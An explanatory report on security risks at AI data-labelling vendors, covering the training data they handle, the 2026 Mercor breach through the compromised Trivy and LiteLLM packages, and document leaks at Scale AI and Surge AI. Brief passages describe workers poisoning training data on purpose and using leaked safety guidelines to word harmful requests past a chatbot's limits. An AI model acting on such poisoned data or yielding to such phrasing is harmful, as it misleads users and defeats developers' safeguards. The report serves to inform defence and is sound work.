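# Security risks from third-party data labelling contractors supplying AI training data

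## What do data labelling contractors do, and what must they be shown?

Data labelling contractors, or vendors, are companies that supply AI developers with human-made training data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all buy from them. Vendors' own staff do little of the labelling. Vendors recruit large numbers of individual contractors, called data workers, to write, rate and check the material online.

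Much of this material goes into post-training. A language model first learns from bulk text, after which it can continue a passage of writing but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and behave as intended. Software can check some of the model's output, for example by testing whether code runs. It is much worse at judging the quality of a legal memo, so developers pay people to assess such work.

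Labelling creates a security problem because the vendor and its data workers have to see information that the developer keeps from its competitors. They cannot judge a model's answers without seeing them, or apply the developer's standards without reading them.

### The data and its uses

The simplest product is an example answer. A data worker writes the reply that a good assistant would give to a request, and the developer trains the model to imitate it, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The example can also be a piece of reasoning. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes how a friend at university did this on Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI. The student sets a mathematics problem with one definite answer, and a model tries to solve it. The student marks the first wrong line and writes the correct step, and the model continues from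 there. It typically takes up to three or four corrections to reach a sound argument. The student earns nothing if the model solves the problem quickly, because the client is paying for examples of the model's mistakes.

Writing good answers is slow, and it is far easier to say which of two answers is better. Preference data records such choices. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on post-training, gives the standard formula for turning them into scores:

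P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r is the score that a separate model, the reward model, gives to an answer. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made. If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to choose either one, and if B scores one point higher, they should choose B about 73% of the time. The developer then has the main model write many answers, scores them with the reward model, and trains the main model to produce the high-scoring kind more often. The workers' choices therefore affect how the main model answers questions that no data worker saw.

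A rubric gives reasons that a preference alone doesn't include, as a list of criteria for one particular task. One example is HealthBench, a public medical test from OpenAI. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative point value and a mark for whether the answer met it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, with a median of 12 criteria for each. About 30% of the criteria described content that the answer should avoid.

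Rubrics are important for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out jobs over many steps. Agents practise in simulated workplaces. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the vendor Surge AI, an invented online shop for computer parts with more than 2,500 customers, orders, warranties and other entries, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. The model in training attempted each task 16 times, each time in its own copy of the shop. Another model checked the final response against criteria written by experts, and the reward was the share of criteria met. Training then favoured the attempts that scored better than the rest of their group. After one pass through the training tasks, the model fully solved 36.8% of the tasks held back for testing, up from 25.4%. Surge sells this kind of product, which is a reason for some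 caution about the result, but the method is common. *Agent-R²* (2026) uses a similar method for office work, with 3,000 worked examples for supervised fine-tuning and then 1,000 rubric-scored tasks.

Vendors also supply test questions, which developers try to keep out of training. A developer runs each new version of a model on them to see where it is weak and decide what data to buy next. Some of these tests are public. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) released 480 tasks from the vendor Mercor, written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, with rubrics and ideal outputs. GDPval, another public test, covers 44 occupations (*Apodex 1.1*, 2026). A private test becomes less useful if its answers leak, because a model trained on them can score well without having the skill.

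### The path of a task

Suppose a developer's researchers find that their new model gives poor advice about medicines. They write annotation guidelines, the instructions on what counts as a good answer, and send them to a vendor. At this stage, only the developer's staff and the vendor's project managers can read them. Lambert describes such instructions as "normally never seen outside the lab". One of the few public examples is the set that OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and later deleted. Lambert also describes a typical contract of about $500,000, which runs over several batches. Much of the early work is discarded as the goals and methods narrow, so the vendor's managers see how the method develops, including the versions that failed.

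Applicants for data work usually talk to an AI interviewer on video, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, and their contracts include confidentiality clauses. Projects run under codenames (circe's friend worked on Green Eggs and Ham and on Cabbage Patch), and data workers often do not know who the client is. The guidelines are now kept in shared documents, and workers ask questions about them in a chat channel, often on Slack, that everyone on the project can read. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a school social worker in Florida who writes tasks for a Mercor project in a team of 40. Another team reviews the model's answers, and a third fills in further information. The social worker estimates that the whole project involves hundreds of people, possibly more.

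Data workers see the task in a labelling tool run by either the developer or the vendor. If the developer runs the tool, it can keep the prompts and answers on its own servers, and workers see them only on screen. If the vendor runs it, the vendor usually holds copies of the prompts and answers.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents, describes such work for OpenAI. The contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises a set of replies. The dashboard leaves out usernames, and OpenAI runs a filter to remove personal details, though the company acknowledges that some get through. Some tasks also include a summary of the user's past requests. Contractors can therefore see the secrets of the developer's customers as well as the developer's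 own.

Many data workers must also install software that tracks what they do on their computers. If the software takes screenshots, it creates another copy of the task that its administrators can view.

Finished work goes to reviewers, who are often data workers themselves. On Outlier, other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every prompt and answer. The vendor then stores the batch, typically in rented cloud storage, where its engineers and anyone who obtains their credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open a system) can reach it. The vendor sends the batch back to the developer, whose researchers train on it, check how the model has changed, and revise the order.

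A labelling vendor may get workers through another company. *Feeding the machine* reports that Scale AI, itself a vendor, asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024. Under such an arrangement, a client's material may be held by a company with which the client has no contract.

### What one record gives away

In a hypothetical labelling task, a physician reads a message from a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The patient has just started the antibiotic co-trimoxazole and asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The developer's unreleased model has written two answers, which the physician assesses using a rubric.

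| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen and warfarin together raise the risk of bleeding | +8 | met | met |
| Notices that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin, and advises a clotting test within days | +7 | not met | met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +4 | met | not met |
| Recommends a dose of ibuprofen | −6 | not met | not met |

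Answer A earns 12 of the 19 available points (8 + 4) and answer B, which caught the antibiotic, earns 15 (8 + 7). The physician marks B as better, adds the comment "A missed the antibiotic", and submits. An outsider who obtained this record would learn four things from it:

- The skill in training: catching a dangerous drug combination that the patient did not ask about.
- The model's current weakness. It missed the antibiotic in one attempt out of two. That could be bad luck, but with a few hundred such records the outsider could work out a failure rate.
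- The developer's definition of a good answer, down to the weights. Noticing the antibiotic is worth nearly twice as much as listing the warning signs.
- Two samples of the unreleased model's output, perhaps months before launch.

The project's codename hides none of this. Some rubrics are public, such as those in HealthBench and APEX-Agents, but developers keep secret which criteria they currently use, how they weight them, and which failures they target. A single record has little value, but thousands of them, together with the guidelines, would give a nearly full account of how one developer teaches its model medicine.

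### The market in late 2026

Data labelling contractors originally supplied simple labels, such as tags for pedestrians in photographs, which take patience but little training to produce. Scale AI grew by organising hundreds of thousands of people around the world to label data for self-driving cars, shopping algorithms and, later, chatbots. As models improved, fewer people could find their mistakes, so vendors sought specialists. Even specialists now struggle. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* describes a mathematician working for Surge AI who writes problems that they expect no model to solve for two years, but ChatGPT answers them in half an hour.

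The pay reflects the change. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for physicians and $60 to $150 for lawyers, compared with $12 to $25 for simple tasks across the industry, according to Dagens PS. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) mentions Juilliard music students who were reportedly helping OpenAI teach a model to compose. But low-paid work continues. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* and found a median wage of $15 an hour.

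Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI are the largest of the vendors compared in Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*, ahead of Turing, micro1 and Invisible. Handshake, a jobs platform for students and graduates, has recently joined them. Estimates of their workforces vary widely. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) puts Mercor's network at more than 5 million experts, presumably counting everyone who has signed up, while Dagens PS reports just over 100,000, citing the company's chief executive. For Surge AI, Dagens PS reports hundreds of thousands of gig workers, while an older estimate in Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge* is about 50,000. None of these totals is a good measure of exposure, which depends on how many people can open a given project.

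Rival developers use the same few vendors. Surge AI supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to Dagens PS, and El Cronista lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Mercor's clients. All four developers have paid Scale AI and similar firms billions of dollars, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

Competing developers use the same vendors for fairly ordinary reasons. A developer may want two hundred chemists for six weeks and none afterwards, so it makes little sense to hire them, whereas a vendor can spread the cost of finding and vetting chemists over several clients. Good specialists are also scarce. Mercor's chief executive says that demand from developers is three to four times what the company can deliver, though it is in the company's interest to say so, and Lambert notes that vendors favour clients with big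 budgets and well-known names. A developer in a hurry goes to a vendor that has already signed up physicians, and so do its competitors. Chinese developers may come to share these vendors too, as Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win them as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Developers can produce some training data without vendors. For some tasks, a short program can tell the better answer from the worse one, so no person has to label the preference. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, describes AI agents that build simulated workplaces, fill them with files, write the tasks and refine the rubrics. Contractors do not have to see tasks generated this way. But vendors remain in business, and in November 2026 an investor in Mercor whom Riley cites still described the leading developers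 as the main buyers of expert data.

### Three kinds of harm

The most obvious danger is that a developer's secrets leak. This can happen through a break-in, such as the one at Mercor in March 2026, or through a careless upload, a talkative data worker or a change of owner. When Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, The Information raised the possibility that Scale would give Meta other customers' post-training strategies. Because developers share vendors, one failure can expose several developers' secrets at once.

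Data workers can also corrupt the data by labelling carelessly, cheating with a chatbot, or planting false examples on purpose. In the warfarin case, a tired physician who prefers answer A for its friendlier tone makes the reward model slightly more likely to favour answers that overlook the antibiotic. A mistake in a rubric affects more of the training, because in a set-up like Corecraft's, one wrong criterion distorts the scores of all 16 attempts every time the task comes up. The developer is also badly placed to notice these errors, since it bought the physician's judgement because it lacked enough medical expertise of its own.

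Loss of supply means the data stops coming, either because the vendor fails or because the client no longer trusts the vendor. Sacra reports that OpenAI and Google cut ties with Scale AI after the Meta deal and that Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, and it credits both events with speeding up Handshake's growth. The clients interrupted their own supply because they feared for their secrets, and part of the work went to Handshake, another vendor that several developers can share.

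## How was the data vendor Mercor breached?

In late March 2026, hackers got into Mercor through third-party software and downloaded data from its systems. They planted malicious code in Trivy, a free tool that programmers use to check software for security flaws. They used this code to steal publishing credentials from the makers of LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI models from many companies. They then released altered versions of LiteLLM that collected credentials from the machines that installed them. Mercor was among the companies affected.

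This is a software supply-chain attack, in which malicious code reaches many organisations through software they all install. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) attributes the tampering with Trivy and LiteLLM to a group known as TeamPCP. The journalist Andy Greenberg, quoted by the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026), describes a cycle in which the group plants malware in a programming tool, steals credentials from the programmers who use it, and uses some of those credentials to publish malicious versions of other tools.

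No public evidence suggests that TeamPCP chose Mercor in advance. But LiteLLM is most useful to companies that work with several AI models, so an attack on it was likely to affect some of the AI industry's suppliers.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The security company Aqua Security maintains Trivy on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. TeamPCP exploited badly configured automation there, according to MITRE's *TeamPCP* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups. The group also posed as Trivy's real maintainers by copying names, email addresses and timestamps from genuine changes onto its own. The altered code fetched more malicious files from web addresses the group controlled. One of the group's addresses was a misspelling of Aqua Security's name. Before reaching LiteLLM, the campaign had also passed through npm (the main index of JavaScript packages), Aqua's internal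 code and the security firm Checkmarx, according to Datadog Security Labs.

LiteLLM's makers ran Trivy in their build system, the servers that automatically test each new version of the library, scan it for flaws and publish it. A build system needs credentials to publish automatically, which makes it a good place to steal them. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explain what went wrong and name three weaknesses (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

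LiteLLM's build system did not pin Trivy. Pinning means fixing the exact version of an outside tool, so that it changes only when someone decides to change it. Without a pin, the system automatically fetched the newest version, and in March 2026 it fetched the compromised one.

LiteLLM also ran all the steps, including the scan and publishing, in one environment. A malicious scanner could therefore read the credentials for publishing the finished product, which it didn't need to check the code.

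Finally, those credentials were long-lived. The environment held fixed secrets for PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python libraries, and for two other publishing channels. A fixed secret works until someone cancels it, so thieves can copy it and use it later from their own computers. PyPI can instead issue the build system a token that expires quickly, which a thief would have to use almost at once.

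Fixing any one of these would have made the attack harder, and LiteLLM has since begun to change all three. This account is the company's reconstruction, which Dholakia and Jaff present as their current understanding, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the stolen token to the compromised Trivy.

### The malicious releases

On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so a user who read it would have found nothing wrong. Most malicious packages on PyPI are new ones, often with names that resemble popular libraries. Users can avoid those by checking the spelling, but these versions were published under LiteLLM's real name.

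LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that in version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in one file of the gateway, the part of LiteLLM that passes requests to AI models. In version 1.82.8, they added a startup file, which Python runs whenever any Python program starts on the machine, even one that never uses LiteLLM.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) describes what the malware did next on an infected machine. It collected keys for logging in to other servers, cloud credentials, database passwords, command history and cryptocurrency wallets. It then encrypted this data and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. If the machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster (a group of servers that run software together), the malware also tried to read every secret in the cluster and install a hidden program on each server so the attackers could return.

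FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, found the malware because one of its computers crashed. The computer had installed LiteLLM as a component of a code editor plugin. Because of a bug in the malware, the startup file launched a new Python process, which ran the startup file again and launched another process, and so on until the computer crashed. Without the bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer.

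FutureSearch reported the problem to PyPI and LiteLLM's maintainers. Meanwhile, someone using the owner's account closed the public GitHub discussion of it, and hundreds of bots flooded the thread with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers probably controlled that account too.

### How long the packages were available

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, a post on the blog Shi's AI Notebook, reports 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. A timeline from the security firm Snyk, reposted in Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, puts the quarantine at about 13:38 UTC, roughly three hours after the first upload.

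The best evidence comes from PyPI, which runs the index and carried out the quarantine. PyPI gives the total exposure as 2 hours and 32 minutes. The first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine followed 1 hour and 12 minutes after that. (The parts fall a minute short of the total, presumably through rounding.)

On these figures, LiteLLM's 40 minutes cannot be right, because it would place the quarantine at about 11:19, and PyPI did not receive its first report until about 11:58. The download count also suggests a longer period. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and puts normal traffic at around 1,700 LiteLLM installs a minute. At that rate, installs of all versions together would come to only 68,000 in 40 minutes, but about 258,000 in 152 minutes. The malicious downloads would be 46% of that larger total, in line with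 PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installs were unpinned and took the latest version. LiteLLM has not explained its figure, but is more cautious in its advice, asking anyone who installed the library without a pin before 16:00 that day to check their systems.

The number of victims can't be inferred from the number of downloads, because automated systems install the same library repeatedly and one company may account for thousands of downloads. An analysis by the security firm CloudSEK, cited by KrebsOnSecurity, found that the attack on LiteLLM had collected secrets from more than 2,500 organisations.

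The dispute matters for judging LiteLLM's candour and for companies working out whether they were exposed, but it matters less for Mercor. A system that doesn't pin its package versions can install a new release within minutes, and the thieves then have its credentials even if PyPI removes the package.

### Inside Mercor's systems

Mercor has published two accounts of the intrusion, both on 25 June. One is a statement on its website, and the other is a letter to affected data workers, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which Massachusetts has made public. According to the letter, the malware let an intruder access some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March and download data. The letter wrongly describes LiteLLM as a code scanning tool, apparently confusing it with Trivy.

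Mercor has not explained how the malicious version got onto its machines. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image pins the versions of its components, and customers who used it were safe. Mercor therefore presumably installed LiteLLM without pinning its version, or installed another package that depends on it, as happened at FutureSearch.

TeamPCP's usual next steps are better documented. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) summarises an investigation by the cloud security firm Wiz of how TeamPCP used stolen credentials. The group used a program to test which credentials still worked. Within 24 hours of confirming one, the group was listing the victim's cloud servers, databases and file stores. It made little effort to hide, and gave some of the resources it created names such as "massive-exfil". Nobody has shown that the intruder at Mercor worked this way, but the dates would fit.

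Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly, but its own dates leave room for doubt. On 24 March, FutureSearch was publicly advising affected users to assume that every credential on an infected machine had been stolen and to replace them all. The intruder at Mercor still had access up to six days later. Mercor may not have realised at first that it had installed the bad version, or the intruder may have found a second way in before Mercor changed the stolen credentials. A large company also has many credentials to replace, and missing one can leave an intruder with access.

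According to Hartman, Mercor became the first organisation to publicly confirm that it was a victim of the campaign, on 31 March. It called itself "one of thousands of companies" hit through LiteLLM and said that outside investigators were at work. The company did not respond to specific questions about what the thieves had taken, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

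### The disputed scope of the theft

By then, a group calling itself Lapsus$ had listed Mercor on its website and claimed to hold the data. An older extortion gang, which threatens to publish stolen data unless the victim pays, has the same name. The table compares the group's claims, as Hartman reports them, with what Mercor (2026) and its notice letter have confirmed.

| Point | Lapsus$'s claim | Mercor's account |
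|---|---|---|
| Way in | A stolen credential for Mercor's virtual private network (VPN) | Malware in LiteLLM |
| Total taken | About 4 terabytes (TB) | An intruder downloaded data; no amount given |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes (GB) | Not mentioned |
| Data workers | A 211 GB user database, and about 3 TB of video interviews and identity documents | Sensitive information of a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
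| Clients | Samples that appeared to include workplace messages | "Very limited" impact on customer information |
| Mercor's employees | No separate figure | None affected |

The two accounts of how the intruder got in could both be true. A VPN gives staff a private connection to a company's internal systems, and the LiteLLM malware stole the kind of credential needed to log in to one. The intruder could have used the malware to steal a VPN credential and then logged in with it. This is plausible, but Mercor has not confirmed that a VPN was involved.

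Lapsus$ published samples of the data. Nolan, citing the news site TechCrunch, lists what appeared to be data from Slack, internal support tickets, and two videos that purportedly showed contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples are decent evidence that the group had some real data, but they don't establish how much, and extortionists have an incentive to exaggerate the total. Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* notes that nobody had independently verified the claims.

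Australian police figures are another reason for caution. Police estimate that TeamPCP took at least 300 GB of data in its whole campaign, which had more than 1,000 victims, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). Lapsus$ claims about 13 times as much from Mercor alone. However, the police figure is a minimum, investigators are still examining seized data, and the figure may leave out material that only Lapsus$ holds.

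For the data workers, Mercor's "very limited" and the claim of 4 TB could both be true. Nolan equates a terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, so 3 TB would hold about 3,000 hours. If we assume an interview lasts 20 minutes, that is 9,000 people, or less than 0.2% of five million. Such a small share of Mercor's experts could still mean thousands of people whose faces, voices and passports are in a criminal's hands. The percentage also makes the breach look smaller, since many of the five million may never have worked on a project or given the company much information.

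The exposure of clients' data is harder to assess. Mercor attributes the limited impact to many customers running the work on their own platforms, which is a good reason to expect less damage than the early reports implied. But this explanation doesn't cover every customer, and the apparent samples of the stolen data included Slack data, which may contain workers' questions about the guidelines regardless of who runs the platform. The lawsuits over the breach also allege that the stolen data included screenshots of contractors' computers. If so, a few may show tasks from clients' own platforms.

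Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* goes further, inferring from the samples that clients' sensitive information "very likely" leaked. That inference is reasonable, but it is based on the type of material in a small sample, which is weak evidence of how much material leaked or how recent it was.

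Mercor has shared findings privately with each affected customer, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (which paused its work with Mercor) probably each know something about their own exposure. They cannot easily tell how much of their rivals' material was also exposed. Mercor has not published the investigators' report. The involvement of Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, and the security firm Latacora gives the investigation some credibility, but the public has only Mercor's summary of it, written while the company was defending itself in court.

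### TeamPCP and Lapsus$

TeamPCP broke into LiteLLM, and Lapsus$ advertised Mercor's data. How one led to the other remains unclear.

The simplest explanation is that the groups were partners. Nolan reports that Wiz researchers believed TeamPCP had recently begun to work with Lapsus$ and other extortion gangs. Such a partnership would make sense, because a group that has just stolen credentials from thousands of companies cannot exploit them all, and an extortion gang has experience of turning access into money. The FBI also says TeamPCP collaborates with other criminal groups, without naming them. But MITRE's entry on TeamPCP, last revised at the end of July, lists only Vect and CipherForce as partners and does not mention Lapsus$.

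According to Infobae's *Un analista de Google se infiltró en una gran banda de hackers* (2026), TeamPCP brought in the extortion group ShinyHunters to make money from its attacks, and the two then fell out. RBC-Ukraine's *Черв'як Shai-Hulud та вигадки ШІ*, which follows a report in Wired, names Mercor among TeamPCP's victims and adds that in April ShinyHunters took the stolen databases and began demanding ransoms for itself.

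ShinyHunters and Lapsus$ may overlap. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) described a group called Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters as a probable merger of Lapsus$, ShinyHunters and a third gang. If some people were using both names in 2026, the link between TeamPCP and the Mercor listing would be fairly direct. But the quarrel in April cannot explain the listing, because Lapsus$ had already claimed Mercor's data by 31 March.

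The two may also have had no arrangement over Mercor. Hartman mentions credentials being distributed to roughly 300,000 users of BreachForums, a criminal forum. If Mercor's credentials were circulating, anyone who obtained them could have used them. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, described TeamPCP to KrebsOnSecurity as a community of skilled individuals without a single operator. If that is right, a member could have passed a password to a friend without anyone agreeing to a partnership.

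On 26 August, Australian police arrested two men in their early twenties near Perth and charged them with a combined 14 offences. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police allege both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP. The charges may not settle who attacked LiteLLM. Before the arrests, the group's self-described spokesperson, who had an obvious interest in distancing himself from the attack, told KrebsOnSecurity that he had stopped working for the group in March, just before the attack, and that someone else had taken over.

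Google may have more information about the breach. Infobae reports that a Google analyst spent months gaining the trust of a TeamPCP member and joined the group's private chat. The analyst learned about a store of stolen credentials, which let Google warn Amazon and Microsoft, and they cancelled many of the credentials before the hackers could use them. ShinyHunters later gave Larsen the full chat logs. Those logs might show how Mercor's data changed hands, but Google has not published an account of this.

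### The data workers' lawsuits

Data workers began suing Mercor on 1 April, the day after it confirmed the breach. HR Dive counted at least four proposed class actions that month in the federal court for Northern California, brought by a few contractors seeking to represent everyone affected. By 23 April the Wall Street Journal had counted at least seven, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

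The complaints mainly allege that Mercor failed to protect information it required people to provide to get work. They mention Social Security numbers, addresses, recorded job interviews, facial biometric data (measurements of a person's face) and screenshots of workers' computers. The biometric data is the most worrying because workers can't change it, whereas they can change a password or, with some trouble, freeze their credit. The recorded interviews also give an impostor a voice to copy.

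One complaint, *Gill v. Mercor*, alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. Mercor gave no total in its June statement. Forty thousand would be 0.8% of its nearly five million experts, so the allegation is compatible with Mercor's "very limited subset". The two sides may be describing the same number, but it is equally possible that the complaint's figure is wrong, since the plaintiffs filed before any investigation had finished.

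Some of the complaints go beyond the hack. Plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, and that it used recorded interviews to train AI models. Plaintiffs in one suit claim that Mercor broke federal rules by sharing background checks with partners. These allegations concern what Mercor deliberately did with the data, so they could survive even if a court found its security adequate. Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that it strongly disputes the "speculative claims" and complies with the law.

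A separate case in Texas, *White and Beltran v. Mercor*, also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve, a start-up whose security certificates are in dispute, as defendants, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. LiteLLM's unpinned scanner and long-lived credentials let the attackers in, but LiteLLM gave its library away and had no dealings with Mercor's contractors. Mercor collected the passports and interviews, chose to use the library and decided how to install it. On the known facts, the contractors seem to have more reason to blame Mercor than LiteLLM, though the courts may decide otherwise.

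Mercor first emailed its contractors about the incident in early April. On 25 June, almost three months after the theft, it began telling affected people which of their information the intruder had downloaded. It offered them two years of free credit monitoring and said it had found no evidence that anyone had used the data fraudulently. The lack of such evidence helps Mercor in court, because people who sue over a breach in US federal court generally have to show a concrete injury, and a risk of future fraud may not be enough. It is less reassuring for the workers, because the FBI warns that criminals linked to TeamPCP are likely to exploit stolen data and credentials long after the original attack.

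The cases appear to be at an early stage. As of early December 2026, news outlets have reported no settlement, no ruling on whether Mercor is liable and no decision to let any suit proceed as a class action. If a suit reaches the exchange of evidence, the plaintiffs will probably ask for the investigators' findings, including how many people's records the intruder downloaded. Mercor may argue that the findings are confidential legal work.

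## How do secrets leak from vendors without a break-in?

Secrets can leave a vendor much more easily than they did at Mercor, where the intruder used malware and stolen credentials. In 2025, journalists read internal project documents that Scale AI and Surge AI had left public. Data workers sometimes post or describe what they see, and a manager who moves to a competitor may take files with them.

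### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its journalists reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents (Ticong, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, 2025). Some documents were marked "confidential", and some could be edited by anyone with the link.

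The Google material included at least seven confidential instruction manuals. They described specific faults of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, such as difficulty with complex questions, and how data workers should address them. The Meta material included labelled audio clips used to train a chatbot to speak, along with standards for how expressive the voice should be. The xAI files described at least 10 projects, including Project Xylophone, which had 700 prompts meant to improve the model's conversation on a wide range of topics.

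A competitor could probably have learned most from the Google manuals, because they combined a list of weaknesses with a method for fixing them. The xAI prompts show which subjects the company wanted its model to discuss, but without the rubrics they don't show what xAI counted as a good reply. The Google manuals had probably been out of date for more than a year when the journalists opened them, since Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024. Their age limits the damage, but it also suggests that nobody restricted access to the files when the work ended.

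Exposed spreadsheets also listed the personal Gmail addresses of thousands of Scale's contractors, some next to labels such as "high quality" or "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks", and others recorded pay disputes and the names of people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". A criminal could use the addresses to email people who work on AI developers' unreleased models, pose as a Scale manager and ask for a password.

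Scale probably shared files through open links because it was quick. Google Docs lets an owner restrict a file to named accounts or open it to anyone who has the link. With named accounts, someone has to add each worker's address and remove it when the worker leaves. On a project with thousands of workers, many staying only a few weeks, administrators would soon fall behind, and new recruits would sit idle without their instructions. A link works immediately for everyone, including workers supplied by another company, and always opens the latest version of the guidelines. But anyone can copy a link and pass it on, and it still works for someone the vendor dismissed last year. Contractors who spoke to Business Insider called the arrangement "incredibly janky".

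An outsider who can edit a vendor's guidelines could change one line, and hundreds of data workers would then apply the wrong standard without knowing it. The outsider could also add a link to a fake login page and collect the credentials of anyone who logs in there. Google Docs keeps earlier versions, so the vendor can easily undo a change once someone notices it. But these changes are hard to notice because project managers revise guidelines all the time and workers expect them to change.

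Nobody has shown that an outsider stole or altered anything through these files. This is only mildly reassuring, because Google Docs doesn't generally identify people who open a public link without signing in, so Scale may have had no way to find out who had read what. The links had certainly reached people who didn't need them, including journalists.

Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it manages. None of the three clients commented. The news came a few weeks after Meta's investment in Scale, when other large customers were already leaving. Disabling public sharing deals with the main fault, but workers can still copy text from documents they have permission to read.

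### Surge AI's guidelines and website list

Two documents from Surge AI also became public in the summer of 2025. The magazine Inc. found the first, a set of safety guidelines for data workers on what chatbots may discuss. It covered medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence, according to Futurism. According to the introduction, most of the changes allowed chatbots to do more than before. Surge took the document offline after Inc. contacted it.

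A spokesperson told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, with deliberately provocative examples. The stated age is hard to reconcile with the last update in July 2024, only about a year earlier, although Surge may have written the original much sooner. The claim about internal research is harder to accept, because the text addressed data workers and told them how to mark answers. It is unclear which client's models, if any, the guidelines were for. Futurism notes that Surge's subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech hires contractors to train models such as Anthropic's Claude, but that doesn't show that Anthropic wrote or used these rules.

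Someone who wants a chatbot to help with something harmful could study leaked safety guidelines for examples near the boundary of what is allowed, then word a request so that it falls on the permitted side. How well this works depends on how closely the finished model follows the guidelines, and nobody has tested that for the Surge document.

The second document, which Business Insider reported on in July 2025, was a spreadsheet of websites that Surge's workers could or couldn't use while fine-tuning Anthropic's models. It listed more than 120 permitted sites, including Bloomberg, the New England Journal of Medicine, the US National Archives and 10 American universities, according to the extracts in Price (2025), *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*. It also listed more than 50 forbidden sites, including the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Reddit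 and Stanford University, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*.

Surge had kept the spreadsheet in an open Google Drive folder and closed it only after Business Insider pointed it out. By then, Scale's similar mistake had been in the news for about a month. Surge either had not checked its own folders in response or had missed this one.

The leak was more awkward legally than commercially, since a rival would gain little from a list of well-known websites. Many of the permitted sites restrict the use of their content, and the Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and the financial research firm Morningstar told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic to use their content for training. Tom's Guide suggests that Surge banned the other sites because of copyright or licensing worries, noting that Reddit had recently sued Anthropic.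 That may explain the ban on Reddit, but it doesn't explain why Surge would allow Harvard and forbid Stanford.

Anthropic said it had not known about the spreadsheet. In a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, a spokesperson said the document came from a vendor working without Anthropic's involvement. Surge declined to comment on this point. If Anthropic's account is correct, its security staff could not have prevented the leak by tracking the files they sent to Surge. Vendors turn a client's wishes into their own training slides, lists and worked examples, and these can reveal a good deal about the client even if the client has never seen them.

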